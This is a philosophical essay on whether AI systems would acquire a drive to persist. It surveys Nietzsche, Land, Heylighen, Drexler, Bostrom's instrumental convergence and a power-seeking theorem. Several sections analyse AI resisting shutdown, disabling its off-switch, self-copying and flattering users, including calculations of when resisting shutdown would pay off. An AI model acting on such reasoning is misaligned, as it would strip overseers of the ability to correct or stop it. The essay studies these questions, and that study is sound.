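In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Friedrich Nietzsche wrote that a living thing wants above all to discharge its strength, and that survival is only one of the most frequent results. He therefore warned physiologists against treating self-preservation as the main drive of organisms. His Zarathustra similarly teaches that "much is esteemed more highly by life than life itself" (quoted in Pericas, 2015).

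A machine with Spinoza's drive to persist would not expand if that seriously endangered its existence, while one with Nietzsche's will to power might take the risk. Nietzsche sometimes suggested that the whole world is will to power, but he offered this as a hypothesis and relied mainly on examples from living things, so he gives little reason to expect the drive in a machine.

### Conatus as a condition of viability

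Yamaki and Churiki (2026), in *Conatus as Viability*, try to make Spinoza's principle precise without attributing any purpose to things. They write P(x, t) for the viability of a system in state x at time t, meaning its capacity to hold together and carry on. Conatus then becomes the condition

E[dP/dt] ≥ 0,

which means that the system's viability is not expected to fall. Rising viability corresponds to Spinoza's joy and falling viability to his sadness. Yamaki and Churiki present the inequality as something that must hold for any entity to exist at all, and not as a law discovered by experiment. A rock can satisfy it without wanting anything.

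However, the inequality is too strong for that role. Suppose a person's viability is 100 at age 30, falls by one unit a year, and must stay above 40 for the person to live. The rate of change is negative throughout, yet the person lives for another 60 years. Falling viability only means that a system cannot last for ever if the fall continues, which is true of every organism that ages.

Yamaki and Churiki propose a rule under which an artificial agent that expects its viability to fall changes how it chooses actions in order to raise its viability. This would give the agent something like a drive to persist. But a programmer has to add the rule, and a program can exist without it. The programmer also has to decide what the viability score measures. Yamaki and Churiki mention options including survival, structural integrity and success at a goal. If the score measured success at a goal, an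 agent could raise it by completing a task that ended in its own deletion.

Yamaki and Churiki hope to align AI with people by making agents maintain the viability of the whole group they belong to. They define this total as

P_total = ΣPᵢ + ΣCᵢⱼ,

where Pᵢ is the viability of member i and Cᵢⱼ is positive if members i and j help each other and negative if they harm each other. A sum of this kind can rise while one member loses. If a machine gains five units, a person loses three and the coupling between them stays the same, the total goes up by two. The condition would then approve of the change, although the person is worse off.

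### A filter or a motive

Freestone's Effective Altruism Forum essay describes self-perpetuation as the only thing that deserves to be called a goal, and applies the idea to AI. Omohundro's chess robot would protect itself in order to go on playing. Freestone thinks this reasoning is backwards, because survival comes first and an AI will only keep up other activities if they help it survive. On this view, even a paperclip maximiser would have to put its own preservation before paperclips.

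Freestone's model is a bacterium that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The bacteria release a chemical signal and glow only when enough of them are together to concentrate it. The squid feeds them sugar, and their light hides its silhouette from predators below. It would be odd to say that the bacteria survive in order to glow, since they evolved to glow because glowing helped them survive and multiply.

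Freestone admits that the general principle, that whatever fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear, is a tautology. The principle describes a filter, but a filter can work on things that have no motives. Imagine 1,000 machines that do nothing to protect themselves. Half have cheap parts and a 50% chance of breaking down permanently each year, and the others have a 1% chance. After ten years, about 452 of the sturdy machines should still be running, and probably none of the cheap ones. Nearly all the survivors would be sturdy machines that had lasted without trying to. A filter can build motives only if the survivors also produce varied copies of themselves, as natural selection requires.

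Freestone also argues that survival must be the final goal because every other goal depends on it. But something can be necessary for a goal without being the goal. A chess player has to breathe throughout a game but does not play in order to breathe. Survival can also be taken care of by someone else. People may keep a cathedral clock running for centuries by winding and repairing it, and a company may keep a useful program running in much the same way.

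Freestone narrows the claim further by conceding that an AI might gain enormous power, destroy humanity and then shut down because nobody was left to run the power stations. Freestone also concedes that we are safe from rogue AI as long as the tasks we give it have no connection with its own survival and reproduction. That condition turns the claim from one about everything that lasts into a prediction about what evolution would do to AI.

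### Thermodynamics

Some people have looked to physics for a universal drive. In 2013, the physicist Jeremy England derived a limit on self-copying. If a replicator copies itself at rate g and decays back into its ingredients at rate δ, then

ln(g/δ) ≤ q/kT + s.

Here q is the heat released for each copy, T is the temperature of the surroundings, k is Boltzmann's constant, and s is the accompanying change in internal entropy, measured in units of k. For a replicator that copies itself a thousand times as fast as it decays, the right-hand side must be at least ln(1,000), or about 6.9. The minimum is therefore higher for durable, fast-growing replicators.

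England later proposed a more general idea, dissipative adaptation, about matter driven by an outside source of energy such as light. When matter absorbs energy while changing shape and gives it off as heat, the change is hard to reverse. Over time, the matter may therefore settle into shapes that look well suited to absorbing energy from that source. This tendency is statistical and depends on the material and on how the energy arrives. It doesn't imply that matter tries to dissipate as much energy as possible, or that a clump of atoms acts to preserve itself.

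Effective accelerationism, an online movement that emerged in 2022 and wants technology to advance as fast as possible, has drawn a moral conclusion from this work. Its founders wrote of a thermodynamic bias towards civilisations that capture more energy, and urged people to follow this "will of the universe". Even if there were such a bias, it would not follow that people ought to assist it. Total entropy increases whatever they do, and a forest fire releases energy much faster than a living forest, so the second law of thermodynamics gives no reason to prefer a civilisation to a fire. Accelerationists still need to argue, on moral grounds, that capturing more energy is good.

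### Intelligence and its own increase

The British philosopher Nick Land thinks the drive to persist and expand belongs to intelligence itself. He opposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Omohundro and Bostrom treat self-preservation, resource acquisition and self-improvement as means to whatever an AI values. Land answers, in a blog post that Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He considers the drive to increase intelligence the most important of them.

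Land argues that nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating instrumental ones. Pollack finds this plausible, since love, loyalty and justice may all have begun as ways for social mammals to spread their genes. But the argument counts against Land's conclusion. If parents now love their children for the children's own sake, that love is a final value, whatever purpose it once served. The same process could turn many different instrumental values into final ones, so it gives no reason to expect all intelligent beings to end up with the same one.

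In another argument, Land adapts a thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent, and might change his values in ways he could not foresee. Land says that refusing it means trusting something else more than intelligence, and that nobody can defend that position without relying on thought.

But Gandhi could instead look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first use the intelligence he has to work out which changes he would accept. He can use thought to decide what to do without making more thought his highest goal. A paperclip maximiser would take the pill only if it expected doing so to produce more paperclips.

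Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, formulates Land's position as the claim that final goals converge to a point as intelligence increases. The standard theory of rational choice doesn't support this. It tells an agent to choose the action a with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(w) U(a, w),

where the sum runs over possible states of the world w, P(w) is the probability of each state, and U(a, w) is how much the agent values the result of the action in that state. Evidence constrains P, but the theory leaves U open. U could count paperclips or measure the agent's own intelligence, and two agents with these goals could be equally good at reasoning.

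Taylor does not think that goals and intelligence are completely independent either. Greater understanding can change the concepts an agent uses to define its goal, so a paperclip maximiser that discovered a deeper physics would have to work out what counted as a paperclip in the new theory. Some goals may be harder than others to preserve through such changes. That would favour some goals over others, but it would not make all goals converge.

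*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), a defence of Land, gives up the claim that intelligence must pursue more intelligence. It accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could exist, and argues only that it would tend to lose to rivals that pursued intelligence directly. The maximiser would have to preserve its goal through every change in its understanding and reject improvements that threatened that goal.

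Even a small handicap could decide a long competition, as it can in natural selection, but a paperclip maximiser's handicap might be close to zero. It could put off making paperclips and put all its resources into research and growth, as its rival does. Its only extra work would be to keep track of what the growth was for. The author grants that it could do science "for now", but doubts that its goal would survive prolonged reflection. That is a separate claim, and showing that the goal is a handicap wouldn't establish it.

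Competition also doesn't always reward more intelligence, because thinking takes time and energy. One reader of the essay pointed out that ants are very successful, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might defeat very clever ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This is a good reason to expect humans to beat ants in such a contest, but it doesn't show that each further increase in intelligence would be worth the extra time and energy.

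The author considers the hardest case to be a single system with a narrow goal that wins early and then suppresses all competition. The author argues that holding on to power forever would take great intelligence. That is true, but the system could value that intelligence purely as a means, and no rivals would be left to outgrow it.

This version of Land's view can at least be tested. The author would count it as evidence against the view if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets as their understanding of the world changed, or if agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursued intelligence in complex environments. For now, much of the essay's evidence comes from humans, whose evolved appetites have led to monasteries, particle colliders and an obsession with chess that can damage people's lives. These examples show that intelligent beings can move far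 from the goals evolution gave them. But the monks were looking for God and the chess players wanted to win, and few of them would have said they were trying to become more intelligent.

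## The view that a constructed intelligence has no drive of its own

Monks and chess players can move away from the goals that evolution gave them, but Heylighen thinks that a language model never had such goals. It can write convincingly about hunger, ambition and the fear of death, but he sees nothing in its construction or history that would give it a stake in its own future.

### Heylighen's argument

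Heylighen uses "values" to mean systematic preferences, and by that definition a language model has plenty of them. It reliably prefers a relevant answer to an irrelevant one, for example. His argument concerns where such preferences come from, and it has five steps:

1. Organisms owe their values to self-production and natural selection.
2. An AI system does not produce or maintain itself. Its data centre needs electricity and cooling, but staff and equipment take care of that, and it plays no part in the AI's decisions. If the power failed, the AI would simply stop. It would not go looking for another supply.
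3. Its goals come from outside. Users set the problem, and the AI can only work out intermediate goals that serve it. Heylighen calls such a system allotelic, from the Greek for "other" and "end". People are autotelic, because they choose goals for themselves.
4. Developers and customers keep the AI systems that are useful to them. They do not select for the ability to survive and reproduce independently.
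5. AI therefore has "acquired preferences" and no "inherent values". It learned its preferences from human texts and ratings, and it applies them when a prompt calls for them.

Some machines maintain their own energy supply, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low. Heylighen could reply that a designer added this behaviour to keep floors clean, and that the robot neither makes its own parts nor resists being switched off. Still, the example shows that engineers can build one part of self-maintenance into a machine without the rest.

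The bigger problem with the last step is that a model could copy a drive to persist from human writing. Heylighen describes the reinforcement of successful answers during training as a form of vicarious selection, like an animal's dislike of bitter tastes. He also argues that models pick up ethical values from human writing. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model is far more likely to continue with "morally wrong" than with an endorsement, because that is what people write. But people also write a great deal about wanting to stay alive, so a model that can absorb their morality from text can presumably absorb some of their attachment to life as well. The argument still gives a good reason not to expect a drive that arises from the AI's own upkeep.

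### The goals of organisms and programs

Boudry reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing an organism's permanent drives from a program's temporary targets. Some moths, for example, have wing markings that deceive predators. Neither the moth nor its genes intend anything, but the genes spread because the deception works, so Boudry thinks we can say that it serves the genes' interests. By contrast, when a deployed language model misleads someone, the model's future does not depend on whether the lie succeeds. He calls this the mere appearance of deception, comparable to a chatbot's declaration of love.

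The contrast is less clear during training. If a false but persuasive answer gets a high rating, training strengthens whatever produced it, and the model becomes more likely to mislead people. Something similar happens to the moth's genes, although they preserve a way of surviving rather than a way of answering.

In his Human Progress essay, Boudry recommends giving future AI systems goals with built-in limits. He suggests telling an AI to pursue a goal only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. Designers might add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces its reward to zero. He rejects Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must protect its own existence, and he can imagine an intelligence that understands the world without striving for anything. The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan, whom Boudry quotes, expects that a superintelligent AI would just sit and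 wait for input.

Much of this is advice about design. It supports the claims that a very intelligent machine need not have a drive of its own and that engineers would be foolish to give it one. But developers train a language model and then find out how it behaves, rather than writing its dispositions line by line, so its goals may lack the limits they intended.

### Intelligence, dominance and survival

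In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued in Scientific American that AI never needed to evolve, so it did not develop the survival instinct that leads to a wish to dominate others. The newsletter Turing Post quotes their line that intelligence provides "merely the means" to achieve a goal. LeCun has since predicted that humans will remain the "apex species" even when machines surpass them in every field. His reason, The Decoder reports, is that people will decide what motivates the machines.

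The psychologist Steven Pinker writes that no law requires intelligent agents to become "ruthless conquistadors", and jokes that women are already an example of an advanced intelligence that evolved without this defect. Boudry quotes this approvingly, but adds in a footnote that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper with their goals.

That footnote shows the limits of what we can learn from humans. People differ greatly in how much they want to dominate, and LeCun thinks this has nothing to do with how intelligent they are. If so, intelligence doesn't require a wish to dominate. But almost everyone, clever or not, wants to stay alive, so comparing people cannot show whether intelligence requires a wish to survive. Chess engines are better evidence because they play brilliantly without any such wish, although only within a game.

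LeCun, Pinker and Boudry are closer to Bostrom than to Land here, since they think intelligence does not determine what an agent wants. Heylighen rejects the orthogonality thesis because he thinks an intelligence needs many values to pick out what is relevant from endless possibilities. But he thinks AI can borrow those values from people without acquiring a drive of its own.

### Loose assemblies

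It may also be a mistake to think of an AI as a single thing that could preserve itself. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) compares what gets selected in biology and in AI. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, which must survive long enough to reproduce. AI developers select parameter settings that reduce errors, network designs that learn efficiently, and training methods and datasets that give good results. None of these choices rewards a system for keeping itself running.

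The finished product may not be a single system either. Drexler points out that an application may call on dozens of specialised models for brief tasks, with no lasting entity in charge. He also describes what he calls fleet learning, in which many copies share updates based on what all of them have encountered, so the knowledge lasts without any individual copy needing to.

Séb Krier of Google DeepMind holds a similar view. In a post reproduced on the blog New Savanna (2025), he wrote that treating future AI as a separate species with its own goals "feels like a category error", though he did not think it impossible. He prefers to describe advanced AI as a collection of complex systems. New Savanna also quotes him comparing it to a stock market and a government office, which process information on a scale no person could but are not creatures.

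Krier later criticised Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which governments slow AI development. He objected to the assumption that advanced abilities must come "packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own". The group replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that its scenario contains many AIs with different values, and that people in AI companies talk about motivations because this helps them predict what AI systems do. Boudry points out that the number of AIs is irrelevant, since Krier was asking whether even one of them would have goals coherent enough to make it a single agent. The argument about prediction is harder to dismiss, because if attributing a motive to a system lets us predict what it will do in new situations, it makes little practical difference whether the system has a unified self.

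An assembly can also act to preserve itself. A company's people and contracts come and go, yet companies build up reserves, hire lawyers and fight takeovers. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticises fears of single-minded AI by citing the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's suggestion that people base them on corporations. But the comparison also shows that a system with replaceable parts and no single mind can still resist being closed down.

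Drexler's 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made an earlier version of his case, describing advanced AI as a set of services. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied on his blog Thinking Complete (2019) that developers might create highly capable AI by training agents in simulated worlds, and that such agents would not stay within narrow bounds merely because people used them as services. Ngo also doubted that every complex task could be split up. To write his reply, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how separate services would share that work. Drexler now accepts that complex work will require lasting knowledge and skills, but denies that it requires a self that wants to persist.

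### Drive and feeling

Heylighen also concludes that AI cannot suffer. He argues that a situation feels good or bad only if it helps or threatens something in whoever is feeling it, and that a language model has no process of self-maintenance for a prompt to disturb. Developers freeze the model's parameters after training, so a conversation in which it writes "that makes me feel anxious" does not change the network. The conversation remains only in the chat history, which someone can delete.

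Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, apply a related idea to a moral dilemma in which there is only enough power for either an AI that begs to stay on or an incubator that holds a silent premature baby. They would unplug the AI. They compare consciousness to a pool of water and particular sensations to waves on it. The pool stands for a living body's continual work of holding itself together, without which they think there can be no sensations.

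They consider the objection that a machine might have sensations without a living body. They answer that such experience would be so unlike ours that it would need a different word. But using a different word would not settle whether the machine was in pain.

Heylighen likewise assumes that feeling requires a body at risk, and his observations about frozen parameters do not establish this. Some sedatives stop patients from remembering pain they felt during a medical procedure. Similarly, the lack of lasting change shows that a model does not stay upset, but not whether it felt anything at the time. There may be other good reasons to doubt that present models have feelings, but the absence of a survival drive is a reason only for someone who already accepts that feeling depends on self-maintenance.

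### Agents that keep working

Heylighen says a language model is active only while processing an input, and Boudry writes that without a request it will "sit there impassively until the end of time". This is true of a model by itself. But in an agent, the result of each action becomes the next input, so the model can keep working for hours without a new request. The surrounding software can also save notes for later, and a timer or an incoming email can start the model again.

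Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, describes two inventions that were spreading early that year. OpenClaw gives an agent access to everything on its user's computer, and Moltbook is a social network where such agents write posts and can take many actions independently of the people who run them.

Agents are also taking on longer tasks. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR wrote that their January 2026 forecasts of that year's AI progress in software engineering looked much too conservative a month later. METR measures the length of a task by the time a human expert would need, so a model that completes a ten-hour task does not necessarily run for ten hours. But success on such tasks does show that an agent can keep to a goal through a long series of steps.

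What a system does while it is active is a better sign of whether it has a drive than how long it stays active or dormant. A dried bacterial spore may do nothing for years, but the bacterium seeks food once it revives. A web server may run for years without doing anything to prevent its own shutdown.

The LessWrong post *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that a system able to complete long tasks probably also "wants" things in a behavioural sense, because it has to keep steering towards a result when obstacles appear. The discussion under the post includes a narrower version of the no-drive view, which is that language models seem to have no preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or the surrounding software gives them some. This version is easier to defend than the claim that AI wants nothing, but less reassuring, because developers of agents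 supply such prompts and software.

Persistence at a task is different from a drive to keep existing. Drexler notes that a system trained to win a game has not been trained to want to play it often, or at all. An agent could work on a project for a month, get around every obstacle, and then let its operators delete it.

### Harm without a drive

None of these writers thinks AI is safe merely because it lacks a drive. Heylighen expects trouble from models that flatter their users, since developers reward answers that people like. He notes that chatbots have already encouraged some people's delusions, with results including psychosis and suicide. Drexler fears the same tendency on a larger scale. Social media algorithms have no wish to survive, yet they have caused addiction and polarisation by maximising engagement.

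Drexler also describes how a model could acquire something like a survival instinct through imitation. Models learn to predict the words of people who value their lives, seek power and plan ahead, and the right context can bring out the same patterns in a model's behaviour. Krier compares this to fiction, where a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI, just as it would write romantically in a romance novel. Mitchell thinks that people mistake this for a real instinct because chatbots use language so well. She points out that nobody worries that Sora, a video generator, will try to secure its own power supply before it makes a video. But she warns that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it is only playing a role.

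Bau (2026), a computer scientist, argues that AI cannot want things on people's behalf, however capable it becomes. A houseplant wants light in the sense that it turns towards the sun, but nobody consults it about urban planning, because it has no authority to decide what matters. This is a good reason for people not to hand decisions about what matters to AI. It is not evidence about what AI will do, because something without authority can still cause harm, as ivy can when it grows on the walls of a house.

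An AI that empties someone's bank account does the same harm whether its drive is real or imitated. The drive's origin matters more for predicting or preventing the behaviour. An organism's drive affects almost everything it does, and a change of context does not remove it. Drexler calls the machine equivalent "contingent agency", because it depends on particular choices about training, design and use. If a certain kind of story prompts the behaviour, developers can train the model to respond differently, or stop it from acting on what it writes.

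Contingent behaviour need not be rare, though. If one task in 100,000 contains something that leads an agent to protect itself at its user's expense, and agents carry out 50 million tasks a day, this will happen 500 times a day. If training made an agent respond this way in most situations, the agent would have a drive to persist in the behavioural sense, wherever it came from.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, agrees that present AI has no real motivation, but sees this as a reason to distrust it. A person who values honesty will usually recognise a new kind of lie and avoid it, but a system that merely behaves as if it had values may not keep doing so in new situations. Kiefer considers misplaced trust in such systems the most serious immediate danger, and thinks that only a machine capable of real motivation could deeply share our values.

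### Machines with needs

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist in the enactivist tradition, told Quanta Magazine that to care about its survival, a machine would need a body whose parts depend on one another and on exchanges with the outside world, with no guarantee that any of this will continue. A humanoid shape would make no difference. A language model does not qualify, because what it writes has no effect on whether it stays intact. It would come closer if a wrong answer damaged the network that produced it.

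Di Paolo imagines a robot that keeps a skill only by using it. Using the skill can make the robot overheat, so it has to balance its temperature and energy against losing abilities it needs to look after itself. If someone gave it a job at a bad moment, it might ask whether the job could wait until tomorrow.

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed a related design in 2019. Animals keep their temperature, blood sugar and other conditions within safe limits, a process called homeostasis. Man and Damasio suggested building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that they could detect damage and judge their actions partly by the effects on their own bodies. They thought this might give a machine a source of motivation and something like feelings.

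A simple rule shows how such a need could compete with a task. Suppose that a robot's battery is *b* per cent full and that its ideal level is 80. Its discomfort is then *D* = (80 − *b*)², and it chooses whichever action has the highest score

*S* = *R* − *λD*,

where *R* is the value of the work done and *λ* is the weight that the designer gives to the robot's own condition. At 30% charge, a job worth 1,000 would reduce the battery to 20% and score 1,000 − 3,600*λ*. Charging to 50% would score −900*λ*. The robot therefore does the job first if *λ* is below about 0.37, and charges first if it is higher. At zero, it would work until it stopped.

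With a high enough *λ*, the robot would look after its battery whatever its job, which is a small part of a drive to persist. But it would do nothing to stop someone from dismantling it while it was fully charged. To give it anything like an animal's drive, the designer would have to add many more needs, or enable it to anticipate threats to the ones it has.

LeCun has himself proposed machines with needs. His 2022 design for autonomous AI includes an "intrinsic cost", a fixed module that measures discomfort. In a robot, it could register excessive force on the body or a low battery, the counterparts of pain and hunger, and LeCun expects this design to give machines emotions. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* objects that several parts of this cost conflict directly with human control. Such a machine could have a survival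 instinct without having evolved, depending on how its designers set the costs.

Kiefer thinks homeostatic rules cannot produce real motivation if they run as ordinary software. He argues that motivation requires "mortal computation", in which a program is inseparable from its hardware and dies with it. Living things, he argues, use random fluctuations in their own bodies when they explore, act and change their habits. A digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations, because its program would fail if stray voltages turned zeros into ones. Kiefer compares such a computer to a sign made of flaming letters. The fire burns by itself but has nothing to do with the message, and any other source of light would do.

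One of the measures of motivation that Kiefer discusses suggests that software could nevertheless behave as if it had a drive. The measure is called empowerment, and it is defined as

*I*(*S*; *A*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*A*).

Here *H*(*S*) is the variety of situations that an agent's actions could lead to, and *H*(*S*|*A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. An agent that can reliably choose between four equally likely rooms has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If it is locked in one room or switched off, its empowerment is zero. An ordinary digital program that maximised empowerment would therefore tend to avoid shutdown, even if nobody had given it survival as a goal.

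Kiefer could say that this program only simulates a desire, but his distinction would not help anyone predict what two robots would do if they behaved identically, one using random heat in its circuits and the other numbers from a formula. His account also applies very widely, since he treats fire as a minimal form of life and accepts that plankton are "deeply aligned" with human beings.

Mortality could still have a practical effect on behaviour. Engineers can restore an ordinary program from a backup, but a mortal machine would lose everything it had learned when its body failed. If it gave any weight to its future, it would have more reason to protect that body. Kiefer does not expect it to protect its body above all else, because he considers openness to change essential to life and compares rigid self-preservation to cancer.

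Most customers would have little use for a machine with its own drive. Di Paolo used to ask his students whether they wanted an autonomous robot, since it might refuse to go to Mars and suggest that they go instead. But Hossaini reports that engineers are already working on machines that fuel themselves. He thinks that a robot that could also make its own replacements might spread like an invasive species, even if it were no more intelligent than a mussel. He recommends engineering standards that forbid machines to take energy directly from their environment, and regular audits of digital networks for unexplained energy use. The ban would not cover a program that copied itself onto other people's computers, because the owners would be supplying the power.

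## The view that any capable goal-seeker will protect itself as a means

A program might copy itself onto other people's computers simply because more running copies make its task easier, even if it has no body to look after and no attachment to life. Omohundro and Bostrom think that almost any capable machine with a goal has reasons of this kind. If they are right, a machine can behave as if it had a drive to persist even though nobody built one in and nothing in its history selected for it.

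### The argument from usefulness

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. His opening example, quoted in Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026), is a chess robot built without special precautions. The robot will resist shutdown, "try to break into other machines and make copies of itself", and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

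The reasoning comes from economics. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to express their goals as a utility function, a numerical score for each outcome, and to take the action with the highest expected utility. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), published on Omohundro's website, applies this to the chess robot. A future in which it is unplugged has very low utility, so the robot adopts the subgoal of preventing that future, even though its designers never mentioned survival.

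The Future of Life Institute's *Could We Switch Off a Dangerous AI?* retells a shorter version of this argument, a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot told to fetch a cup of coffee disables its own off-switch so that nothing can interfere, because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Bostrom is more cautious, and applies the argument only to agents whose final goal extends some way into the future. His more general claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because these would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The five he lists are preserving themselves, keeping their final goals unchanged, improving their own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources.

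Bostrom argues that for an agent that can copy itself, as a program can, keeping the same final goals matters more than the survival of any one copy. But he thinks an agent may sometimes have reason to change those goals. It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trust it, or delete part of a complicated goal that takes up a lot of memory and will almost never matter.

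*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Once an agent abandons a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it is not failing to pursue any goal it has. This seems right about an agent whose goals drift. But an agent that plans ahead can assess a change before it happens. A paperclip maximiser would refuse to change its goal because it would expect the change to lead to fewer paperclips.

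### What survival is worth

The argument implies that survival has a definite value to an agent, which depends on its goal and its situation. If *G* is how fully the agent achieves its goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the worth of survival is

*W* = E[*G* | the agent continues] − E[*G* | the agent stops],

where E stands for the expected value. Suppose that the coffee robot has a 0.9 chance of success if it keeps running. If it stops, there is still a 0.2 chance that somebody else will bring the coffee. Survival is then worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If a second robot is standing by that would do the job equally well, survival is worth 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and the first robot has no reason to mind if its owner switches it off. For a drone that can reach its goal only by blowing itself up, the worth of surviving the mission is negative.

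Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. Whether a robot promotes the delivery of coffee by staying on depends on the alternative. It does if the job would otherwise go undone, but not if the standby robot would take over.

Resisting shutdown may not help a machine reach its goal, even when surviving would help a lot. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that the comparison has to include the drawbacks and consequences of each course of action. Suppose the coffee robot has a 10% chance of preventing its shutdown, and that after a failed attempt its alarmed owner would probably give up on coffee, reducing the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.05. Resistance then gives an overall chance of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135, which is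 worse than the 0.2 it would get by complying. The robot would need about an 18% chance of preventing shutdown before resistance became the better choice. A more capable machine would have a better chance, so the argument for self-protection is more worrying for powerful systems than for weak ones.

Leaving the switch alone can also help an agent that is unsure whether it has understood its goal. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 90% chance of being worth 1 to its owner and a 10% chance of being worth −2. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If it leaves the switch alone and its owner stops only bad plans, the expected value is 0.9. Clark accepts that agents with genuine doubts about their objectives would prefer to defer to people, provided people judge well enough. If the owner also stopped 30% of good plans, deferring would be worth only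 0.63, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

Unlike the drive of living things, this drive to survive as a means to a goal disappears once the goal is safe. A robot that has delivered the coffee, and has no other goal, has no reason to protect itself, whereas an animal that has eaten, bred and raised its young still runs from a predator.

Some goals, however, are never fully secured. The paperclip maximiser could always make more paperclips, so survival would remain useful to it until something else could do the job at least as well. The same is true of many ordinary assignments, such as keeping a website running. Even after finishing a task, an agent may think that staying on to check its work would raise the chance of success from 0.998 to 0.999. That gain of 0.001 gives it a reason to protect itself if doing so has almost no downside. An observer could easily mistake such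 behaviour for an animal's attachment to life, unless a better replacement arrived and the agent stopped protecting itself.

### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Land opposes, is that even a very intelligent machine could in principle have almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A superintelligence could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and Bostrom thinks such a goal would be easier to build in than human values. If he is right, we can't count on intelligent machines to have good goals, which makes the prospect of a machine protecting itself much more alarming.

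The philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire supports the thesis. If he was right, a machine could learn everything there is to know without changing its final goal. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, because a machine might have some other desire that always outweighs them, or might reason so differently from us that it has nothing like beliefs.

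He also distinguishes being intelligent from being reasonable in a richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays. Many people would call this preference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning, and would presumably use that skill to schedule painful dental work for Tuesdays.

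A few combinations of intelligence and goals are unstable. For example, a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns which combinations are possible, not which are likely, so it doesn't imply that developers pick goals at random or that they will find it easy to give a machine the goal they want.

According to the orthogonality thesis, we can infer little about an AI's final goal from its intelligence. According to the convergence thesis, we can still predict some of its behaviour. Together they imply that a machine might be very good at defending itself in the service of a goal that no human would endorse. Bostrom mentions that we could also base predictions on knowing what goal the designers managed to build in, or on knowing that the machine inherited its motives from a human, as a detailed simulation of someone's brain might.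 Language models may partly inherit human motives, since they learn from what people write.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Bostrom doesn't specify how wide his "wide range" of goals is. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the idea precise enough to prove a result. They represent the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function represents the goal by giving every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

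A hypothetical robot stands in a hallway with two doors. One leads to permanent shutdown, and the other leads to a lobby with three rooms, any of which the robot can stay in for ever. Its only goal is to maximise its average reward over an endless future, so the moment it spends in the lobby doesn't count. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the shutdown state and the three rooms. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the best policy keeps the robot on. With 99 rooms, the best policy would keep it on in 99% of the possible assignments.

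The general theorem uses the same kind of counting. Suppose that relabelling states could turn one set of long-run outcomes into part of a larger set. Then for every reward function that favours the smaller set, swapping rewards between states gives one that favours the larger set. So of all the ways to distribute the same rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Shutdown is typically a single state that leads to no others, while staying on leads to many, so most reward functions favour staying on.

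Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the rules of movement but ignore the usual score. Walking into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Avoiding the ghost is best under most ways of assigning rewards to states.

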